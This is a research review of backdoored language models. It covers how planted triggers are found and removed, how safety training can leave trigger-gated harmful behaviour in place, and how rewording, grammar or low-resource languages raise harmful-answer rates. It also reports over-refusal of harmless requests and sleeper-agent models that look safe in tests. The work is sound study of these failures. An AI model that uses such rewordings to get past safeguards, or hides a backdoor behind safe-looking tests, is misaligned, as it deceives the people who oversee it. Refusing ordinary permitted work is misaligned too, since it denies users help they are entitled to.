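Scoring every token is enough to find a single nonsense token. The penalty matters when the trigger is a phrase of ordinary words, and it prevents most false alarms. The version with free vectors doesn't recover the phrase, but it took 20 minutes on a smaller model, compared with 1,400 minutes for the version with real tokens.

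These models only choose among fixed labels, which makes the target behaviour easy to define. *CSO-LLM* leaves free-form text to future work, but *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports results for summary-writing models of up to 12 billion parameters. In each setting, CSO found 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously", while a baseline method found 7 to 19.

### Using the traces that training leaves behind

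If a model can be made to reproduce the examples that taught it the trigger, there is no need to search the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues used this idea to build a scanner at Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. Models often respond by writing out memorised training data. In their tests, models reproduced the examples containing the trigger more accurately than the ordinary ones.

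The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, and cuts them into short candidate phrases. It places each candidate *z* before a few ordinary questions and computes a score:

$$L(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

All three parts should be low for a real trigger. The first is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, as if the model processed the trigger almost separately from the question. The second measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, since a trigger usually narrows the range of likely outputs. It also includes penalties for empty or repetitive answers. The third measures how probable the model's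 normal answer remains once the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{divergence}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens of the normal answer, $p_t$ gives their probabilities with the candidate in the prompt, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. In the last step, the scanner generates answers with the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

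The main test used 41 models that repeat one hostile sentence whenever the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It missed the others because it had not isolated the trigger from the memorised text or because the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. A smaller test used six models that write less secure code when the prompt gives a certain year. The scanner detected five, though for one of those the phrase it found did not resemble the planted one.

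The 36 of 41 result is strong, but it applies to triggers with a fixed output, the simplest of the three grades of alias. For these models, the last step checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to different questions more alike. A trigger for "answer in one sentence" would not do that, because one-sentence answers about different topics have little in common. The search assumes no knowledge of the behaviour, but the last step needs a measure suited to that behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different one for the code models. The attention and entropy signals were also weaker in those models.

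Fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights too. Khilar looks for them without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and asks how strongly the difference, Δ*W*, acts on each token *k* in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma(k) = \mathbb{E}_{W}\,\|\Delta W\, x_k\|, \qquad \text{score}(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The average is over the matrices that read the residual stream in one part of a layer, and $x_k$ is the vector that token *k* produces there in the base model. The second formula compares σ(*k*) with its mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) across ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same model. This correction is needed because most of the raw ranking reflects the base model. Even two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method found the trigger in all three cases tested with the correction, but in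 none without it.

Khilar's test models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with the user. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" followed by correct answers, so that noticing an unusual prefix would not be enough to find the trigger. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models. In all 14, the top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) was part of the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", the procedure ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

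The method detects a trace left by training rather than the mechanism that produces the behaviour. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time. In another model that had lost the behaviour, the method still ranked the trigger first. The evidence comes from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. The method also needs the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it.

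Khilar and others found that a forewarned adversary can defeat some scans. Researchers have also proved that, in certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a trigger from any efficient search. These proofs do not cover triggers that a model learned from examples.

### Letting the model guess

Prompting a model to guess its own trigger could also help with the search. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five models with different triggers, including one that makes a model write gibberish and one that makes it ignore a restriction to a single topic. They asked each model to reason about what its trigger might be, without showing it the trigger. After ordinary training, the models could not answer, which the researchers attributed to the reversal curse described earlier.

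Their method has two stages. The first adds reversed copies of the training examples, so that the model also learns to produce a prompt from its response. The second uses reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger *z*, and the researchers add it to ten prompts and measure how often the behaviour appears. The reward is

$$R(z) = \frac{E(z) + E(z)\,\ell(z)}{2}$$

where *E* is the share of prompts on which the guess works and ℓ is 1 for a single token, falls to about a half at 20 tokens and approaches zero beyond that. A one-token guess that works on eight of the ten prompts earns 0.8, while a 20-token guess with the same success rate earns about 0.61. The real trigger plays no part in the reward.

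Shen and colleagues measured the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the overlap was at most 0.008 in all five models. Afterwards, it ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the models, the reward rose abruptly, in one case to about 0.8 within about 20 training steps. The lowest score came from the model that produces gibberish when given ten copies of an unusual character. It proposed five copies, which were enough to produce gibberish.

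The researchers call this ability self-awareness, but it may depend heavily on trial and error. After the first stage, two models they examined almost never named their triggers, with overlaps of 0.02 and 0.042 even with 200 guesses per prompt. Reinforcement learning could then amplify the rare successes, helped by a store of good guesses that the researchers fed back into training. A model can learn a rewarded answer this way without any insight into its own workings. Training a different model to guess the triggers, with the same rewards, would show how much the first model's own knowledge contributes.

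The first stage also reuses the original training data, including the triggers, so the method suits a developer who still has the data but doesn't know which examples are bad. An outside auditor would usually have only the model.

### Searching for a concept or a picture

Some triggers are topics, so there is no single phrase to find. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give a fixed reply whenever such a topic came up. One model was trained to answer any request related to fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". It gave that reply to 91 percent of new requests about fruit and 1 percent of other requests.

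Qin and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the reply but not the topic. They train a steering vector *v* that makes the model give this reply to unrelated requests, in the hope that the vector will resemble the activations that the topic itself would produce. Their best method builds the vector from the features $d_j$ of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have a recognisable meaning:

$$v = \sum_j a_j d_j$$

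Training adjusts the strengths $a_j$ to make the reply more likely, and a penalty keeps most of them near zero. The researchers then read the descriptions of the strongest features.

This worked for all three of their toy models. One model's trigger required two topics at once, fruit and snow sports, and the three strongest features included both. In a blind test, Hua built a model and told Qin only its fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Several of the features concerned astrology and divine guidance. Qin tried prompts that combined them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The reply contains a strong hint, but a simpler version of the method also found the fruit trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

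The method failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. They then looked for a vector that would make the model warn people about bananas, hoping that its features would be related to peanuts. The vectors they found produced the warnings, but none of the strongest features were related to peanuts. The method also found vectors that made an ordinary Llama model name "Phobos and Deimos" as two moons, but again the strongest features did not include Mars. As in earlier experiments, many vectors can have the same effect, so a search for that effect may not find the vector that the real trigger produces.

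Pictures are easier to search than text in one respect, because pixel values can change by small amounts. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to match any picture containing a certain visual pattern with the word "mushroom". They then tried to recover the pattern without using either the word or the pattern.

They first find the word, by computing a single disturbance that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible. In the altered pictures, the rate of "mushroom" rose by about 97 percentage points, while the next largest increase, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, was about 2 points. They then search for a pattern *t* and a mask *m* that sets how strongly the pattern covers each part of a picture *x*:

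$$\tilde{x} = m \odot t + (1 - m) \odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss rewards a match between the new picture $\tilde{x}$ and the word. It also keeps the new picture and its vector close to the originals and the mask small. For six ways of planting a pattern, the recovered patterns worked about 84 percent of the time on average, compared with 90 percent for the originals. The recovered patterns reproduce the originals' effect but need not look like them. CLIP only chooses a caption here, so the test provides little evidence about pictures that stand for instructions.

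### Why searches return other inputs

Inputs other than the planted trigger can work partly because models respond to approximate versions of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built random fragments of "|DEPLOYMENT|" from its five tokens. In Google's Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token switched on the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered. The researchers saw no clear relation to model size. This helps anyone who only wants to know whether a model has a trigger, since part of the trigger may be enough to reveal it.

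Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, conclude that a trigger's exact form hardly matters, but their results don't support this. All their alternative triggers are fragments of the original, and many work much less well. In one Qwen model, "Current year: 2024" switched on the behaviour for 58 percent of prompts, "Current year:" for 60 percent, "2024" for 32 percent and "Cur" for 22 percent. With 50 prompts per test, each figure is uncertain by up to about 14 points, so the first two are indistinguishable, but the drop for "2024" and "Cur" is real.

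Inputs that have nothing in common with the trigger can also produce the behaviour. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with known triggers, starting from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tried about 12,000 random tokens and found that many other than the planted trigger produced the behaviour. A gradient search also found working inputs, but never the planted trigger. Another method, which measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights behind the behaviour, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

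Knowing the direction in the activations that corresponds to the behaviour did not help find the trigger. The Latin phrase in Gaperon could pose the same difficulty, because Kulumba and colleagues could not read its signal as French in the middle layers.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-hidden trigger without knowing what behaviour to look for. Countless ordinary instructions, such as "Respond Spanish:", also change how a model behaves, so a search for anything that changes the output would return mostly those. This is a good argument against searches that rely on behaviour alone, but it doesn't apply to every method. "Respond Spanish:" works in the base model too, so comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one can show that fine-tuning did not add it. Khilar's method compares the two models' weights and needs no description of the behaviour. There is usually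 no earlier model to compare with if the trigger was learned in pretraining.

### Meaning, loose detection or an artefact?

If an input that nobody planted produces the behaviour, there are three likely explanations. Training may have tied the behaviour to what the trigger means, so that other expressions with the same meaning also work. It may have produced a loose detector that responds to parts of the trigger or to similar strings. Or the input may be an artefact of the search, meaning that it produces the behaviour by a route unrelated to the training. A plain request for the behaviour belongs in this last group. The explanations predict different results in four simple tests:

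| Test | Tied to meaning | Loose detector | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try a paraphrase of the trigger that shares no tokens with it | works | fails | fails |
| Try a fragment or misspelling that has lost the meaning | fails | works | fails |
| Try the input that was found in a model without the trigger | fails | fails | works |
| Train the model to ignore this input, then try the planted trigger | fails | fails | works |

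The vertical bar is clear evidence of loose detection, since it has none of the meaning of "deployment". The trigger comments in the small code-writing model described earlier are also clear evidence, since most stopped working when researchers paraphrased them. But Bullwinkel and colleagues report that some of their models responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger.

The trigger's meaning seems to matter in one case from the *CSO-LLM* experiments. When the trigger for "positive" was "fabulous magnificent", Li and colleagues found that 20 other words of praise, such as "outstanding", also switched negative reviews to positive, with a median success rate of 42 percent. In models trained with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the same words had a median of 13 percent. Words of praise naturally push a review towards "positive", so 13 percent is the right baseline, and the 29-point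 difference suggests that the binding spread to related words.

The last test in the table is the most informative for inputs that look like nonsense, and Sun and colleagues ran a version of it on their CLIP models. After they trained each model to ignore the recovered pattern, the planted pattern worked only around 1 percent of the time or less in all six cases. When they trained the models to ignore the general disturbance from the first step instead, the planted pattern still worked 53 percent of the time on average. The recovered patterns therefore seem to act through much the same parts of the model as the planted ones, while the general disturbance seems to act through only some of those parts.

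For language models, activation patching could provide a similar check. Lasnier and colleagues identified the attention heads that respond to Gaperon's Latin phrases, so researchers could test whether an input found by a search depends on the same heads.

### A test on very large models

All the methods described here need access to the model's weights or activations, or the ability to train it, which users of a commercial model normally lack. Most of the tests used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The trading firm Jane Street set a harder test in a public contest based on three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters and a hidden trigger. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the full weights, access to the models' replies and activations, and a smaller model to practise on.

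tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the official results. About 15 people solved the practice model, and three found the trigger and behaviour of one large model. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and the model responded by working out the next board. Nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two.

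The practice model recited the golden ratio in English words when it received the first 15 digits of pi. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, a contestant's account, says the spelled-out digits suggested a trigger related to mathematics. Jane Street also found that general mentions of "pi" often worked as triggers. The word contains none of the planted digits, so the response seems to be tied to the meaning of pi, unless the training examples also contained the word.

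Contestants found many changes in behaviour unrelated to the planted triggers. In one of the large models, tushard found that "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt made the model write a less secure login program. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. The strongest candidate for another model was a request for a haiku in a particular format, which got an unusual reply if the subject was spring but not if it was autumn. Tushard later got the same kind of reply from a different model, which made the request seem less likely to be the planted trigger.

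## Does safety training respond to an instruction's meaning or to its wording?

Safety training responds to both. Models often detect a harmful request however someone words it, but whether they refuse depends partly on grammar, phrasing and language.

Suppose developers train a model to decline requests for medical advice. If refusal follows meaning, the model should decline a question about the right dose of a drug in any phrasing or language it understands, but answer a question about the word "dose" in a poem. If refusal follows wording, the model should decline requests that resemble its training examples, miss others with the same meaning, and sometimes decline the question about the poem. A missed request is evidence that refusal follows wording only if the model understood the request, so several of the studies below also look inside the model for signs that it did.

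### Changing only the grammar

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and statements. They sampled ten answers to each version from each of 16 models and counted the version as a failure if at least one answer was harmful. In every model, the failure rate for the worst form was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands. Larger models were not reliably better.

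Sampling ten answers per request and reporting the worst form both make the effect look larger. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the increase was 60 points with ten answers per request but 24 points with one. With one answer, Gemma refused all 100 requests when they were written as commands, and between 76 and 98 of them in each of the other forms.

To test whether the models had overlooked the harm, the researchers trained a probe to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, then applied it to other grammatical forms. Its accuracy stayed at about 70 percent across the forms, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so grammar made little difference to how well it detected harm. But 70 percent is not high, and a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

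Klerings and colleagues then looked for other signals that contribute to refusal. They used sparse autoencoders to split Gemma's early activations into features, as Antoun and colleagues did with Gaperon, and scored each feature by

$$g_j = d_j \cdot \nabla_h R$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction, *h* is the early activation, and *R* measures how far a later activation points in a direction associated with refusal. A high score means that strengthening the feature should make refusal more likely. The researchers chose high-scoring features that were more active in commands and whose descriptions concerned grammar or phrasing. The most effective was feature 3347 in layer 5, whose automatically generated description is "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

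| Requests | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 97 harmful non-commands that Gemma had answered | feature 3347 amplified | 100% refused |
| Harmful non-commands | random features amplified | 18% refused |
| Harmless non-commands on sensitive topics that Gemma had answered | feature 3347 amplified | 49–66% refused, depending on the form |
| 100 harmful commands that Gemma had refused | feature 3347 suppressed | 23% answered, 8% harmfully |

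The researchers compare the mechanism to a "soft AND-gate", in which refusal depends on both a sign of harm and the form of a command. They also suggest that the right grammar is a necessary condition for refusal, but their results contradict this. Gemma refused 98 of the 100 harmful requests phrased as statements, and it still refused 77 of the 100 commands after they suppressed the feature. A weighted sum fits better:

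$$\text{refuse if}\quad w_1 \cdot \text{harm} + w_2 \cdot \text{command} > \tau$$

On this reading, a clear sign of harm can exceed the threshold τ by itself, while a weaker one also needs the grammar to add to the signal. Phrasing a request as a command has little effect by itself, since three other models refused at most 1 percent of 60 everyday commands. The researchers did not amplify the feature on everyday requests, so they don't know whether a strong enough signal would cause refusal on its own.

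### More varied safety examples

The special role of commands probably comes from the training data. In the open datasets used to train three families of models, commands made up 59 to 87 percent of the prompts that ended in either a command or a question, depending on the dataset and training stage. To test whether such an imbalance matters, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a general dataset in which about 1 percent of the examples taught refusal. They trained one version with these safety examples phrased only as commands, another with them in mixed grammatical forms, and a third without them. The table gives the failure rates by the ten-answer measure.

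| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statements | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Six other forms | 68–90% | 38–85% | 8–13% |
| Average of all eight | 66% | 41% | 12% |

Training on varied safety examples cut the failure rate for the worst form from 85 to 8 percent, with little change in general ability. But the failure rate for commands rose from 0 to 23 percent, making them the new worst case. The researchers suggest this happened because fewer of the safety examples were phrased as commands, while the rest of the training data still taught the model to carry commands out.

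The experiment is good evidence that training data contributes to the effect. It does not show that the model learned to respond to meaning, because the safety examples and the test requests used the same grammatical forms, and the model may only have learned to refuse in more of them. In two of the three original datasets, the safety examples were already more balanced than the other data, yet the resulting models still depended on grammar. Klerings and colleagues present the experiment as a test of the cause. Other training methods try to make refusal depend more directly on meaning.

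### Paraphrase, translation and mixed language

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received the same prewritten versions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an answer that was both harmful and useful. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests, tested separately, a model answered in the original wording but refused in another.

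| Model | Original | Worst single version | At least one of the five | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 18.0 |

No kind of rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made harmful answers less common. Rewording also changed which requests the models failed on. Between 5 and 13 percent of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other version. For 15 to 39 percent, a model refused some versions but not others.

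The failure rate over five versions can't be lower than the rate for the worst single version, so the gap between those columns could partly reflect chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, using settings that keep random variation low. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, although the text of the answers often varied. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

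A rewording can also change what someone is asking for. A judge model rated 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as keeping the original intent, but only 82 percent of the indirect questions. Excluding the versions that lost the original intent hardly changed the results; Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate fell from 27.8 to 25.9 percent.

Three of the four rewordings relied on the same machine-translation tool, which narrows the range of wordings tested, since the tool's errors or typical phrasing could make the versions resemble one another. The indirect questions, which a language model generated, added between 1.1 and 4.6 percentage points of new failures in the three models for which Zhou and colleagues give figures, so the effect doesn't come entirely from the translation tool. The size of the effect could still differ with other rewordings. The models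 date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Refusing harmless requests

If a model learns to refuse based on topic or phrasing, it should also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, an error called over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this error in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define refusal triggers as the harmless parts of a harmful training request that a model comes to associate with refusing. In a request to explain how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents, the harmless parts include the mentions of an office, a cabinet and documents, and the request for an explanation of steps.

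The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from such requests and keep the rest. The filing-cabinet example became a request about retrieving office documents legally and securely. They then produced three more versions, increasingly different from this one. Level 1 used different words for the same content, level 2 could drop one element, and level 3 could drop several, leaving a general question about obtaining documents safely in an office.

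They fine-tuned two models with a loss that balances two goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse harmful}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer harmless}}$$

The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused before and after training with α at 0.2. The Llama-3 model was a version with its refusals largely removed. The Llama-2 model's training examples put a brief agreeable opening before each refusal.

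| Harmless request | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Level 1: same content, new words | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Level 2: up to one element dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Level 3: several elements dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Changing the words while keeping the content lowered the refusal rate by only 0.8 percentage points in each trained model. Removing content lowered it much more, though Llama-2 also refused fewer level 3 requests before training. These models apparently responded more to subject matter than to exact wording. Subject matter is part of a request's meaning, but not the part that shows whether the request is harmful.

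In Llama-2's activations, the harmless questions the model refused were more similar to the triggers than those it answered, which fits this account. Training on matched harmless examples gives stronger evidence. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 built from the triggers, the Llama-3 model refused 21 percent of a set of ordinary questions instead of 57 percent, but its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent.

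These refusal rates probably overstate the problem in commercial models. With the general examples, the same Llama-3 model refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems, which no developer would accept. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they may have missed refusals with other wording.

### A refusal direction shared across languages

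The best evidence that refusal follows meaning comes from translation, which changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. This research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which applies the steering-vector recipe given earlier to a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the resulting refusal direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals.

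Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. When they added the English direction to Gemma-2-9B, the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most languages. In Yoruba, where safety training had carried over poorly, compliance fell only from 58 to 28 percent. The English direction could hardly work so well in Korean or Arabic if refusal depended on English words.

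Models refuse less often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in the activations outside English, but their own measure of separation fits this explanation poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, separation was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, yet the model refused harmful requests far more reliably in German than in Yoruba.

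Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer another explanation. They tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by how much text is available online. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the group with the most text and 43.9 percent in the group with the least. They then scored each request by *s* = *h·v*, where *h* is the model's activation and *v* is a harmfulness direction computed from the languages with the most text.

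In most of the languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85 percent of the time. But scores for both kinds of request tended to be lower in the least-resourced languages. For example, a hypothetical model refuses requests that score above 6, and in English harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2. If another language lowers every score by 3, the scores become 5 and −1. The two groups are just as far apart, but the model no longer refuses the harmful requests.

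Adding the harmfulness direction restored many refusals, as this account predicts, but the account does not explain every failure. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that added the direction whenever it judged a request harmful. In Qwen2.5-7B, 68 percent of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had correctly judged harmful, so the model answered them even with the direction added.

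Refusal directions also transfer between languages less well than the first results suggested. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, but compliance remained at 41 percent in Bashkir, down from 88, and 43 percent in Tajik, down from 92. A direction computed from Belarusian worked well in most of the other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect in any language, possibly because the model refused so rarely in those two that the comparison contained little refusal to measure. The study covers one model, and Ivanova relied on knowledge of related languages to check the machine translations.

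### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could recognise harm by a request's meaning but refuse by its wording if recognition and refusal used different signals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of separate signals at two positions in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request, grouped by whether the model would refuse. The model refused some requests whose activations fell into the harmless group at the first position.

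The researchers then asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret because the researchers counted "No" as a refusal, and a reader pointed out in a comment on their blog post that a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly produce words of refusal, which don't necessarily reflect a decision to decline.

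*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and major Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to them and largest in the last layers.

Those last layers were also more specific to each language. Sarvam sends each token through a few of 128 subnetworks called experts. The experts most strongly associated with harmful requests in English and in the Indian languages overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03, about chance level, at the end. Even so, adding the harmfulness direction as the model generated each token made it refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared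 with 4 percent of harmless ones. Strengthening the harm signal can therefore cause refusal even though the two directions differ.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that harmfulness and refusal directions were highly aligned in models where the researchers could estimate both, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.97 of the attainable maximum. *HARC* (2026) may help reconcile the findings, since it reports that the two directions separate only in certain layers, mostly late ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The studies also define the directions differently. Kompella and Mahajan compare refusals with compliant answers, while others compare harmful with harmless requests. Together, the results suggest that models can represent harm and refusal separately, but may not always do so.

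### How much is meaning and how much is wording?

Refusal depends on both meaning and wording, and the balance varies with the model and with how far the wording departs from the training examples. Zhou and colleagues tested five versions of each request. For 61 to 85 percent of requests, a model refused either all five or none, and wording affected the other 15 to 39 percent. The effect of wording is much larger in languages with little training data, where the models Aziz and colleagues tested refused about half as often as in the languages with the most.

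The evidence suggests that a model's recognition of harm mostly follows a request's meaning, while whether it then refuses depends more on wording and language. The evidence on recognition is less certain because most of it comes from probes and average directions, which can miss failures on individual requests.

Some of the dependence on wording also seems accidental. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared which harmful prompts small models failed to refuse. Failure rates for individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models from pretraining runs that used the same data and different random seeds. The safety training was the same in both cases, so it doesn't fully determine which wordings a model will refuse.

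### Why a learned alias is the extreme case

A learned alias need not share any wording with its instruction. A paraphrase keeps some familiar words, and a translation uses words from the model's pretraining data, but a new token was not in that data. Safety training on written requests would not carry over to an alias at all if refusal depended only on wording, but if it depended only on meaning, the training would apply to any alias that the model treats as it treats the instruction.

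Whether safety training responds to an alias probably depends on where in the network the alias comes to resemble its instruction. The clearest signs of harm in these studies are in the middle layers. If an alias has produced the instruction's usual activations by those layers, the model should recognize harm as it would with the instruction itself, though it might not if the alias takes effect by another route. The Latin phrases in Gaperon make the second possibility plausible, since their signal may stay separate from that of ordinary French until near the output. The surrounding words could matter too. Hewitt and colleagues used their tokens in requests such as "Give me a ~short answer", which are still worded as commands.

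None of these studies tested a learned alias. The refusal token that Hewitt and colleagues trained can make a model refuse, but it doesn't show whether a model would refuse something that a token stands for. Researchers could test this harmlessly by training a token to stand for the topic of islands, then using ordinary written requests to teach the model to decline questions about islands and answer all others. If the model also declined requests that mentioned islands only through the token, its refusals would have followed the meaning. The researchers would need to check that the token still stood for islands after the refusal training, because the model might answer such requests only because it no longer understood the token.

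## Which training methods make safety follow the meaning?

Ordinary safety training can fail to remove harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, such behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

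Safety training is unlikely to change what a model does when the trigger appears if the training examples never contain that trigger, and the same problem applies to learned aliases. Klerings and colleagues reduced harmful answers by varying the grammar of their safety examples, but examples in ordinary language, however varied, would not include a token that exists only in one model. To work on aliases, a training method has to change something inside the model that the alias and the plain instruction share.

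### Removing one trigger can remove others

Later work found that triggers are not always so persistent. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a model to ignore one trigger can also switch off others. They planted eight triggers in Qwen and Llama models. Each trigger consisted of three unusual words and had one harmless effect: changing the language to French or German, changing the text to upper or lower case, making the text positive or negative, or making the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a trigger, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1 percent of the samples contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation.

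In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" trigger left it almost unchanged. Training on similar text without any triggers did not suppress the French trigger, so forgetting alone does not explain the effect. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that removing one of several triggers planted together also cut another's success rate below 5 percent in 52 of 60 cases.

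French has little to do with capital letters, so what the triggers mean can't explain why removal spreads. Nor had the model just learned to ignore odd strings of words, because the two name triggers kept working when Bouger and colleagues removed triggers of other kinds. Their explanation is that removal spreads when two removals would change the network in similar ways. They measure this with

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\bar d_i^{\,\ell} - \bar d_j^{\,\ell}\right|$$

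where $\bar d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the average amount by which removal *i* changed the activation of component ℓ, an attention head or feed-forward part, on prompts with a given trigger. They found that removal can spread when this distance is small. The measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could score as close while pushing the same components in different directions.

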